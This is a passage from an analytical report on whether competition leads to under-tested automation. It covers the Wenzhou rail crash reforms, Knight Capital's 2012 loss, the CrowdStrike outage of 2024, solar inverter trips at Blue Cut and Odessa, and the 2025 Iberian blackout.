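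A more relevant reform came in March 2013, when China abolished the Ministry of Railways. A new state company took over the trains, and a separate National Railway Administration took over safety regulation. Dong had recommended a similar body, a professional train safety authority with power over both engineering and operations. China's Ministry of Transport's *铁路设备质量安全监督管理办法* (2023), a set of rules on the quality and safety of railway equipment, requires companies that make signalling control software to hold a license. The regulator and the railway both still belong to the state, so they are less separate than a government agency and a private company would be, but the organization that wants to open a line no longer makes the final decision on whether the line is safe.

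Wenzhou remains the only crash to kill many passengers on China's high-speed network, which more than doubled in length to 19,000 kilometers by the end of 2015. *Cause Analysis and Preventive Measures of Guizhou D2809 Train Derailment Accident* examines a later derailment, in June 2022, that followed a debris flow and left one person dead and twelve injured. In November 2025 a test train hit construction workers near Kunming and killed 11. Initial reports said the workers had gone onto the track before receiving permission.

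This record fits Pinker's account of societies that learn from accidents, though the changes came only after 40 people died. It is hard to tell how much the new regulator contributed, because the government also reviewed safety across the network and slowed its expansion for a while, and fatal collisions between high-speed trains were already rare before 2011.

### Was national prestige a form of competition?

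China's high-speed railway had no competitor on its own tracks, but it had an international audience. The Associated Press called the bullet trains a prestige project that had once ranked with the country's manned space program. *Design Flaws Cited in Deadly Train Crash in China* (LaFraniere, 2011), a New York Times report, described hopes of making them a symbol of technological and industrial progress. China also wanted to sell high-speed trains abroad. The two trains that collided used technology from Bombardier of Canada and Kawasaki of Japan, companies that China might one day have to compete with for orders. If prestige means standing among nations, this could reasonably be seen as a race.

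But the evidence about Wenzhou shows pride and ambition rather than fear of a rival. Nobody has produced a memo or speech in which an official worried that Japan or Europe would get ahead if the LKD2-T1 spent another six months in testing. Export ambitions could even have been a reason for more testing, because a crash could put off foreign buyers. If any wish to impress other countries counted as competition, almost every large public project would qualify, and calling a project competitive would explain very little about it.

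CRSC may have faced rivals for the contract, since the investigators criticized the ministry's handling of the bidding for the equipment, but there is no evidence that fear of losing the contract led the institute to cut its testing short. Corruption may also have caused haste. Liu lost his post in February 2011, accused of taking kickbacks on high-speed rail contracts, and a minister who profits from contracts has a reason to sign them quickly. However, nothing in the published findings connects a bribe to the decision to install this equipment.

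The best comparison is probably with the Darlington and Sizewell reactors, whose state-owned operators also faced no threat from rivals. The clearest difference is that Ontario Hydro and Nuclear Electric each needed approval from a regulator that could refuse it, whereas the Ministry of Railways needed only its own. The ministry's reviewers could have asked for the missing tests, so it did not lack information in the way the FAA did with Boeing.

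Nuclear plants and railways differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that a separate regulator would have prevented the crash. The crash does show that a body that both builds and approves a system can put under-tested automation into service, even without market competition. It does not show how often this happens, and the same ministry had opened thousands of kilometers of high-speed track by 2011, most of it without a fatal accident.

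## Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024: software put into live use without basic checks

The signalling equipment at Wenzhou was new, but companies also put new software into live use when they update a working system. In August 2012 the stock trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server during an update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers with a small file that had passed only a faulty automatic check. Knight was preparing for a rival's launch on a fixed date, while CrowdStrike had no such deadline. The CrowdStrike crashes affected airlines and hospitals that had no chance to test the file themselves.

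### Why Knight wanted to be ready on August 1

When an American buys shares through an online broker, the broker usually sends the order to a wholesaler and rarely to a stock exchange. A wholesaler, such as Knight or Citadel, pays the broker for the order and can fill it privately if the wholesaler matches or beats the best public price. Wholesalers like these orders because individual investors seldom know more than the wholesaler about where a price is going next. Knight's chief executive, Joyce (2012), told Congress in June 2012 that most of the trades Knight executed were for individual investors.

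The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) wanted some of this business back. According to Bloomberg News' *SEC Approves NYSE's Program To Lure Orders From Individuals*, the exchange's share of trading in its listed companies had fallen from 82 percent in 2003 to less than 25 percent in May 2012. It planned a Retail Liquidity Program, in which trading firms would post hidden bids and offers only for individuals' orders, at prices slightly better than the best public ones. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) describes the program as partly an attempt to take business from Knight.

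Knight opposed the plan. In March 2012, its general counsel wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, that "the potential for unintended consequences is substantial", The Trade reported. The SEC approved the program in early July, and the exchange set the opening for August 1. Knight then had to change its software so that its customers could take part. A wholesaler that wasn't ready might have had to tell brokers that it could not reach prices available elsewhere. WatersTechnology's *Knight Debacle Calls for Regulatory Scrutiny—and Caution* recalls a 2006 interview in which Joyce said that when market rules change, "things can break your way if you're prepared", and that a firm that isn't prepared ends up in a bad situation.

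### The server that Knight missed

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The fault was in SMARS, a program that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until it had filled the whole order.

SMARS still contained the code for an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself. This did no harm while the feature stayed off.

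In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote code for the NYSE program to replace the old Power Peg feature. They reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, to activate the new code. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight began installing it on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody noticed. The group that ran SMARS had no written procedure for installing code and did not require a second technician to check the work, although other groups at Knight had written procedures.

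An operator learns from a staged rollout only if the first servers do real work while people watch. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time, but the NYSE program had not opened yet, so there were presumably no live orders to show how the reused flag behaved.

Orders for the new program began arriving on the morning of August 1. From about 8:01, some of them caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

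After the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending new orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw a large position build up when the market opened in an account with a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced the limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. SMARS kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which then started running Power Peg too.

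Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices. Five days later, six investors led by Jefferies put $400 million into Knight in exchange for most of the company, according to Financial Advisor's *Bats Plans Retail Stock Program To Rival NYSE Initiative*.

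### The Flash Crash and the rules on trading software

Regulators had already tightened the rules after an earlier failure, the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Schapiro (2012), in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable*, blames disorderly trading in a stock-index futures contract that spread to the shares themselves. Schapiro, who chaired the SEC at the time, called the heads of every exchange to a meeting within days. The exchanges then introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which pause trading when a price falls too far too fast, and adopted clearer rules on which mistaken trades they could cancel.

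A circuit breaker provides independent protection because it can limit the damage from a runaway program even if nobody knows why the program is malfunctioning. But it responds to prices, so it may not stop a firm from losing a great deal by trading huge numbers of shares whose prices hardly move. Schapiro credits the clearer rules on cancelling trades with limiting the harm to other investors in the Knight episode.

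The more relevant reform was the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, so it already applied to Knight, and SMARS did not comply. Knight is therefore a clearer example of under-testing than the 737 MAX.

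Knight thought it complied with the market access rule. Its staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that each one worked, but they had not done a hazard analysis of what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had generated live prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement of the rule.

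Rules on testing were weaker. The SEC's Automation Review Policies, which dated from the 1987 stock market crash, covered exchanges and were nominally voluntary. In 2004, Congress's auditors recommended that the SEC strengthen the procedures firms follow before introducing new trading software. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the SEC still had not updated the policies. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other major trading venues, but not brokers such as Knight, to test their systems. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

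### How much the deadline explains

Knight had less than a month between the SEC's approval and the opening. James Angel, a finance professor whom Gandel interviewed, said exchanges usually try a new trading platform on a few stocks first, but this one opened for all stocks at once. The exchanges were also competing by constantly changing their rules. By early August, the NYSE had made 35 changes that year and Nasdaq had made 93, so trading firms had to keep adjusting their software.

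The exchange replied that it had published the details the previous October, that Knight and other firms had successfully tested the system earlier in the year, and that it had told firms to begin with a few stocks. Knight's rivals faced the same date and do not seem to have had similar trouble. Joyce himself said the exchange was not at fault.

The history of the fault also counts against the deadline as an explanation. Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years and had skipped the retest in 2005, long before the NYSE proposed its program. Checking eight servers would have taken very little time, and the SEC does not blame the deadline in its findings. There is strong evidence that Knight had a competitive reason to be ready on August 1, but hardly any that the date caused it to skip a check it would otherwise have made. The deadline probably mattered mostly because it led Knight,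 whose practices were already careless, to update servers that still contained an old fault.

There is better evidence of competition weakening safeguards elsewhere in the industry. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with people at more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they applied fewer checks to some orders because each check takes time, and a slower order may miss its intended price. A few firms put altered code into live use within minutes. Two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange interviewed, had experienced at least one out-of-control program. One firm had two, the second caused by its fix for the first.

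These firms were removing checks on live orders, which is different from cutting short the testing of new software. The SEC did not find that Knight had left controls out of SMARS to make it faster. *Technology and Trading Roundtable* (Leuchtkafer, 2012), a letter to the SEC, comes closer to describing a rushed release. It cites a trade magazine in which technology executives said that pressure to rush a feature to market can override the need to get it right. This is weak evidence because the executives are anonymous and the quotation is second-hand.

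Some experts thought that better testing was the wrong remedy. *Why Knight won't be the only one* (Cendrowski, 2012) quotes Ed Schlesinger, an engineering professor, who said that nobody can know how one firm's program will interact with thousands of others until it is in the market. Bernard Donefer, another professor, wanted regulators to focus on limiting the damage. Schlesinger is right about market interactions, but Knight's fault lay entirely inside its own software, and a test could have found it in 2005. Donefer's point is stronger, because a limit on how many orders SMARS could send, or an automatic shutoff, would have made the missed server a small problem.

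Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) objects to this way of reading the SEC's findings because a list of things people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. This is a fair warning against blaming the technician, who made an ordinary slip. It is a less persuasive defense of the firm, because a second person checks an installation to catch such slips.

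Knight's case also fits poorly with the standard economic explanation of poor safety, because Knight bore most of the cost itself and nearly went bankrupt. Like Boeing's managers, it had a strong financial reason to avoid the failure but did not see the danger.

### CrowdStrike and the 21st field

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, works partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it monitor almost everything the computer does and load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before other programs. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

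The company updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, and between versions it sends small files, called Rapid Response Content, that list patterns of behavior for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new feature for detecting attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a detection pattern could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. For each field, a pattern could specify what to match or use a wildcard, which matches anything. If the 21st field had a wildcard, the sensor did not read the missing value and worked normally.

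| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Tests during development | All the test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on March 5 | The test pattern accepted any value |
| Four sets of patterns in live use, from March 5 to April 24 | None of them used the 21st field |
| Automatic validator on July 19 | It assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |

On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of patterns, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. When sensors looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, they read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. A bounds check, which confirms that an item exists before a program reads it, would have prevented the crashes, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

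CrowdStrike ran several checks, but they all had the same gap, much as Intel's tests of the Pentium did. The validator also compared each file only with the written definition and never loaded it into a sensor. The definition did not match the sensor, so the file passed the check and then failed on real computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the patterns because it trusted the validator, the March stress test and the earlier successful releases.

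### Why customers could not test the update

CrowdStrike was much more careful with new versions of the sensor. It tried each one on its own computers, then on those of customers who had volunteered for early releases, before releasing it to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions did not apply to Rapid Response Content. A hospital that had chosen to keep an older sensor still received the July 19 file at the same time as everyone else, provided its sensor was version 7.11 or later.

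Microsoft's certification did not make up for the missing checks. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor to Microsoft for testing with the content files current at that time, but it releases later content files between certifications. The company classifies these files as configuration data rather than code, which is technically accurate, but they can still crash a computer.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had reached about 8.5 million Windows computers. It disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Some hospitals postponed non-urgent operations, and emergency call centers in several American states, including Alaska and New Hampshire, had outages.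 Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because many crashed again on restarting and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online by July 29.

Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but the harm was widespread because large organizations use CrowdStrike on the computers they most need to protect. A spare computer is little help if it runs the same sensor and receives the same file. Sizewell B's four sets of equipment had a similar weakness.

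An operator may therefore test all of its own changes and still run under-tested software, because a supplier can also change the system. A utility that relies on a supplier's AI model takes a similar risk if the supplier can replace the model without asking. An operator could insist on approving every update, but for security software this would sometimes mean waiting while an attack spreads.

### Speed against attackers

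CrowdStrike says in the executive summary of its preliminary review that security products routinely deliver content updates to stay ahead of new threats. This is a serious justification for sending content so quickly, because attackers can break into many companies within hours of finding a new method, and a security product that takes a week to respond may be useless against them.

Urgency does not justify what happened on July 19. The file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike has not said that it was needed to stop an attack in progress. Sensors crashed the next time Windows notified them of the relevant kind of message, so a short trial on the company's own computers would very probably have revealed the fault. Even without a trial, releasing the file first to 1 percent of the computers that eventually crashed would have limited the damage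 to about 85,000 computers. An urgent update could go through both a trial and a limited first release in minutes.

In its root-cause report, CrowdStrike accepted at least part of this, writing that each new set of patterns should go out in stages. The company already released its sensors that way, and gradual release was a well-known practice in the software industry. The July 19 file was therefore under-tested by the engineering standards of the time, even though CrowdStrike's rules did not require more.

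The evidence that competition caused CrowdStrike's 2024 failure is weak. Both of the company's reports discuss speed against attackers, not against other security firms. Customers compare security products by how quickly they detect new threats, so CrowdStrike may have feared looking slow, but that is speculation. Delta has sued the company, alleging that it cut corners on testing for profit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to proceed, without deciding whether Delta's claims were true.

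### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Within weeks, CrowdStrike had corrected the number of fields and written tests that put something other than a wildcard in each one. It now tests every new set of patterns before release and sends it to a small group of computers first. If these behave normally, the update moves to larger groups, with a pause after each step to look for problems. Customers can decide when and where they receive updates. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

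Microsoft focused on the weaknesses in Windows that had made the crash so damaging. In June 2025 it announced that security companies in its partner program must release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also announced a recovery tool for computers that cannot start. Some partners would get an early version of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike had said in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

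Customers who now delay CrowdStrike's updates are partly protected from a faulty file, but they also go longer without the newest defenses. They depend on other customers to receive the update first and find its faults.

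## Electricity grids: automatic controls in solar plants and data centres that grid operators had not tested

CrowdStrike's file did so much damage because millions of computers ran the same sensor. Solar plants have a similar weakness, because thousands of the devices that connect them to the grid can share one maker's settings. Since 2016, brief, ordinary electrical faults have repeatedly led groups of solar plants to cut their output at once. Grid operators had studied many of these plants before connecting them, but usually with computer models that left out the controls that later caused the cuts.

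### How an inverter responds to a fault

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which flows one way. The grid carries alternating current, whose voltage rises and falls in a regular wave, 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe. An inverter converts direct current to alternating current by switching transistors on and off rapidly. It stays in step with the grid by using a control called a phase-locked loop, which continually estimates where the grid's wave is in its cycle.

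A conventional generator has a heavy spinning rotor, so physics largely determines its first response to a disturbance, while an inverter's response depends on its programming. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), a regional body that oversees grid reliability, explains in *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* that inverter makers lacked adequate specifications of what the wider system needed.

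Lightning, fires and broken parts regularly cause short circuits, or faults, on power lines. Circuit breakers usually disconnect the damaged line within a tenth of a second. Until then, voltage drops over a wide area and its waveform is distorted. Generators should stay connected during this time, which engineers call riding through the fault. If too much generation disconnects, supply no longer meets demand, the grid's frequency falls, and automatic relays start cutting off customers.

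But an inverter also has to protect its electronics, which a surge can destroy instantly. Its controls therefore select within milliseconds whether to keep supplying current, pause until the voltage recovers, or trip, which usually means shutting down for about five minutes.

Grid operators keep enough power in reserve to replace the largest loss they expect from a single failure. A group of small plants is safer than one large plant when their failures are independent, because they are unlikely to all fail together. If each of 20 plants had an independent one in 100 chance of tripping during a fault, all 20 would almost never trip at once. But the chance of losing all 20 would be close to one in 100 if they shared a faulty setting and met the same distorted wave.

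### Blue Cut: a frequency that never occurred

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a group of high-voltage lines. The fire caused 15 line faults that day, and breakers cleared them all normally, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. One fault, at 11:45 a.m., lasted about 42 milliseconds. In response, solar plants cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, although the fault had not disconnected any of them.

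Inverters that misread the grid's frequency accounted for about 700 megawatts of the loss. Their makers had set them to trip within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 hertz (cycles per second). The true frequency never went below 59.867 hertz, but the fault made the voltage wave jump to a different point in its cycle, and the inverters measured the jump as a drop in frequency.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. One full cycle is 360 degrees. If a fault shifts the wave by Δ*θ* degrees and an inverter measures the frequency over *T* seconds, the error in hertz is:

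Δ*f* = Δ*θ* / (360 × *T*)

If the voltage's phase jumps back by 11 degrees, a frequency measurement taken over 10 milliseconds will be off by about 3.1 hertz, so a healthy 60-hertz grid appears to be running at 56.9. A measurement taken over a full second will be off by only 0.03 hertz. The maker and California's grid operator agreed to fix the problem by having the inverters wait five seconds before tripping for low frequency.

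The makers had chosen the faster setting partly because they misunderstood a NERC standard. A table in the standard listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz. NERC meant that a generator was allowed to trip at that frequency to protect itself, but the makers thought it was required to trip. The grid lost about another 450 megawatts because inverters paused their output when the voltage fell more than 10 percent below normal. Some plants' connection agreements explicitly allowed this.

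The inverters had also passed certification tests, but like Epic's sepsis tool, they had been tested for the wrong conditions. The tests drew on a 2003 standard for small generators on local distribution lines, which was mainly meant to make generators disconnect when the local grid failed. Electrical codes required solar developers to buy certified inverters, so developers were installing equipment that conflicted with NERC's standard for large plants.

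After the fire, makers played recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model showed the false frequency. They could presumably have run a test like this before selling them. The Blue Cut inverters are still a doubtful example of under-testing as defined earlier, because the standards of the time were contradictory. Later events are harder to excuse. Once the local utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. NERC sent warnings to the industry and published detailed guidelines in 2018 and 2019.

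### Odessa: the same faults in Texas

On May 9, 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, and caused a fault that breakers cleared in about a twentieth of a second. The gas plant lost 192 megawatts. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 megawatts, about a quarter of what solar was producing in Texas at the time. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) divides the solar loss by cause:

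| Cause | Megawatts lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | 389 | Inverters shut down when the wave suddenly shifted |
| High voltage at the inverter | 269 | A spike lasting milliseconds passed a fixed limit |
| Pause with slow recovery | 153 | The plant's main controller held back its inverters |
| High voltage on the plant's own lines | 147 | Protective relays tripped without a delay |
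| Low frequency | 69 | Protection acted on a brief or mistaken reading |
| Unknown or not analyzed | 85 | Data were missing or the losses were small |

The maker whose inverters caused the largest loss later said that their other protections were enough to prevent damage. It was already shipping newer inverters with this trip turned off, but would turn it off at existing plants only if the owners asked. Even turning it off might not be enough. One plant tripped for loss of synchronism in May, updated its inverters, and tripped again on June 26, in a smaller event, because of excess current.

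Some inverters caused the high voltage that shut them down. When a fault lowered the voltage, they injected a kind of current that raises it. This helped during the fault, but they kept injecting it for a moment after the breakers had cleared the fault and the voltage was back to normal. The voltage at the inverters then rose to more than 30 percent above normal, and they tripped. In a different group of plants, the inverters and the main controller had each followed their instructions, but nobody had coordinated the two.

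Texas had another large loss of generation near Odessa on June 4, 2022. NERC later reported that solar output had dropped by about 1,700 megawatts, and that many of the plants involved had also reduced output in 2021. By the time of the 2022 loss, the problem was well known and the plants' owners had been discussing it for a year.

### What the connection studies left out

Before a plant connects, its owner gives the grid operator a computer model of it. The operator uses the model to simulate nearby faults and check that the plant would stay connected. The usual simulation, called positive-sequence, averages the electrical wave and advances in steps of about a quarter of a cycle. It worked well for large spinning generators, but it misses most of what an inverter's fast controls do. The alternative, an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, follows the shape of the wave and takes much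 more work.

NERC and Texas RE listed nine causes of solar plants tripping during the Odessa event and earlier ones. The usual type of simulation could accurately represent only one of them, while an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation could represent eight. They concluded that engineers should have found all of these problems before the plants connected.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had required electromagnetic transient (EMT) models for inverter-based plants since 2016. It had them for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants it reviewed, but it had generally not checked the older models and used them only for special studies. In ERCOT's quality tests, several plants' models did not reproduce the trips that had happened. The models appeared to lack the thresholds, time limits and fixed logic of the installed equipment.

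The operator had therefore approved the plant using a simulation that wrongly showed it staying connected. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar flaw, because it checked files against a written definition that did not match the sensor.

The problem extended beyond Texas. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* counts 10 large disturbances since 2016, with unexpected losses totalling nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of them between 2020 and 2024. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four disturbances in the western United States in 2024, the largest of which involved a loss of 1,046 megawatts.

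These totals add up separate events over eight years, and the losses described here did not cause widespread blackouts because the grids had enough reserve. The same settings could affect far more capacity as solar grows. After Blue Cut, NERC's task force estimated that a single fault in California could lower the voltage enough to make 7,200 megawatts of inverters pause. It calculated that the inverters would need to recover within five seconds to leave a safe margin before relays began cutting off customers.

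### Who could see the problem

There may be no one involved in an inverter plant who understands all of it. The inverter's manufacturer writes the control code and commonly supplies a detailed model in a form that hides the code from competitors. A consultant may choose the protection settings. The owner runs the plant, and the grid operator sees the model and a summary of its output. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* attributes many of the modeling problems to "a lack of ownership, accountability, and technical rigor".

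At Odessa, most owners did not know that their plants had behaved abnormally until ERCOT asked. Several owners told investigators that their plants had "operated as designed". One could not explain what equipment its relays were supposed to protect. The 30 percent voltage limit was fixed in the inverter's code, where plant staff could not change it. Only one plant could supply recordings from individual inverters that had tripped, because the manufacturers' default settings did not save recordings for such minor faults.

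Regulators also had trouble seeing the problem because they audited plants on their paperwork. An owner could comply with the standard by documenting that its settings would not trip the plant within the voltage range where tripping was forbidden, but the plant could still trip when the voltage was well within that range. NERC had no standard that required owners to report these trips.

Settings can also change after the study. Since March 2021 ERCOT has required new plants to verify that their adjustable settings match the model, but the rule did not apply to plants already connected. Extending it to them would have been difficult, because the people who designed an old inverter may have left and some makers have gone out of business. One maker told NERC after Blue Cut that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to stop them from pausing at low voltage.

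### How much competitive pressure was there?

The best-documented pressure was to connect plants quickly. NERC and Texas RE described "a delicate tradeoff" between speed and studying the plants properly, and said that doing both was often unrealistic. Texas had about 7,200 megawatts of solar in May 2021. By that August, developers had signed agreements to connect around 25,000 megawatts more by 2023. Once the parties had signed, the grid operator had limited power to demand changes.

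Competition plausibly made this worse. Developers usually bid against each other to sell power, often at a fixed price and with a date by which the plant must be running. A developer who pays for a detailed study and extra recording equipment has higher costs than one who doesn't, and may lose its place if the work delays the project. But the Blue Cut and Odessa findings don't show any developer skipping a particular test for fear of losing a contract. The documents show pressure to connect plants, which could have come from climate targets and rising demand as well as from competition.

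A simpler explanation may be that the failures cost the owners almost nothing. If all 1,112 megawatts lost at Odessa had stayed off for five minutes, the plants would have lost about 93 megawatt-hours of output. At an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour, that is less than $3,000 across more than a dozen plants. Unlike the reactor owners in Hausman's study, a solar owner had little reason to pay an engineer to investigate a five-minute interruption, even though many such interruptions at once could endanger the grid. Economists call this kind of harm to other people an externality, and it would exist even if the owner had no competitors.

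Most owners said after Odessa that they had not fixed anything and did not plan to. NERC found that they generally knew about its voluntary guidelines but did not follow them. For plants built after 2019, this is a fairly clear case of under-testing, because the industry had published what good engineering required and the studies fell short of it.

### Mandatory standards

In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, issued Order 901, which required NERC to write mandatory rules. MRO's *IBR and DER Performance* lists the subjects covered as data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance. Two of the resulting standards directly address the failures at Odessa. One requires inverter-based plants to stay connected during specified disturbances, and the other requires owners to find, analyze and correct unexpected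 losses of output. MRO's *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* reports that the final ballot on a standard for verifying models closed in October 2025.

In May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, asking owners and grid planners to tighten their technical requirements and studies. In *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), NERC acknowledges that planners had not predicted the major losses since 2016. Hawaiian Electric, although outside NERC's jurisdiction, told its state regulator about the alert during a competitive tender for new plants, in its *Notification on NERC Level 3 Alert*. A tender is a sensible place to deal with the problem because careful bidders are no longer at a disadvantage if every bidder has to meet the same requirement.

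Order 901 gave NERC until November 2026 to finish submitting the standards and called for all of them to be enforceable before 2030, so 2026 is too early to judge compliance. If the schedule holds, the lessons of the Blue Cut fire will have taken up to 14 years to become binding rules.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind because it was caused by excessively high voltage.

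Generators help control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the ordinary power they produced, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, regardless of the voltage.

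Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth on the grid, first mainly in Spain and Portugal and then across Europe. Grid operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage in Spain. Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 the high voltage tripped a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused the next loss. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of power and could not stop a rise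 in voltage.

Part of this resembles what happened at Odessa. The panel found that protection settings at many plants did not match the requirements. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Small rooftop systems that grid operators could not see or control also tripped. The panel recommended that operators check protection settings and investigate unexpected trips that happen on ordinary days, before similar trips contribute to a blackout.

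Other causes had nothing to do with untested automation. The rules allowed the fixed-proportion mode. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage but had not used the capability. It planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025. Spain also let its main lines reach 435 kilovolts at times, above the usual European limit of 420. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435. Staff had to switch on by hand the equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32 about 42 percent of that equipment's capacity was disconnected, and there was no time to connect it. Better automatic control might have helped, so leaving a job to people can also be dangerous.

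The grid operator and the generating companies blamed each other. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said the events had far exceeded the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. It also said that conventional plants had not controlled voltage as required and that some generators had disconnected improperly. The companies replied that Red Eléctrica had not scheduled enough plants capable of controlling voltage.

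The panel's findings give each side some support. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, but the rules set no response time and no financial penalty. The operator controlled the manual switching. The panel did not assign legal liability. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that Portugal and France supplied data promptly, but several Spanish distributors and generating companies did not provide what the panel needed.

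The blackout also raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The findings largely support him, although the way Spain had connected its renewables contributed to the voltage problem.

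The Iberian blackout is therefore good evidence that wrong settings can go unnoticed across a large fleet of plants and then cause problems all at once. It is of little use for judging the effect of competition, because the panel's published conclusions do not identify anyone who skipped a test to keep up with a rival, and much of the weakness lay in rules that applied to everybody.

### Data centers that disconnect together

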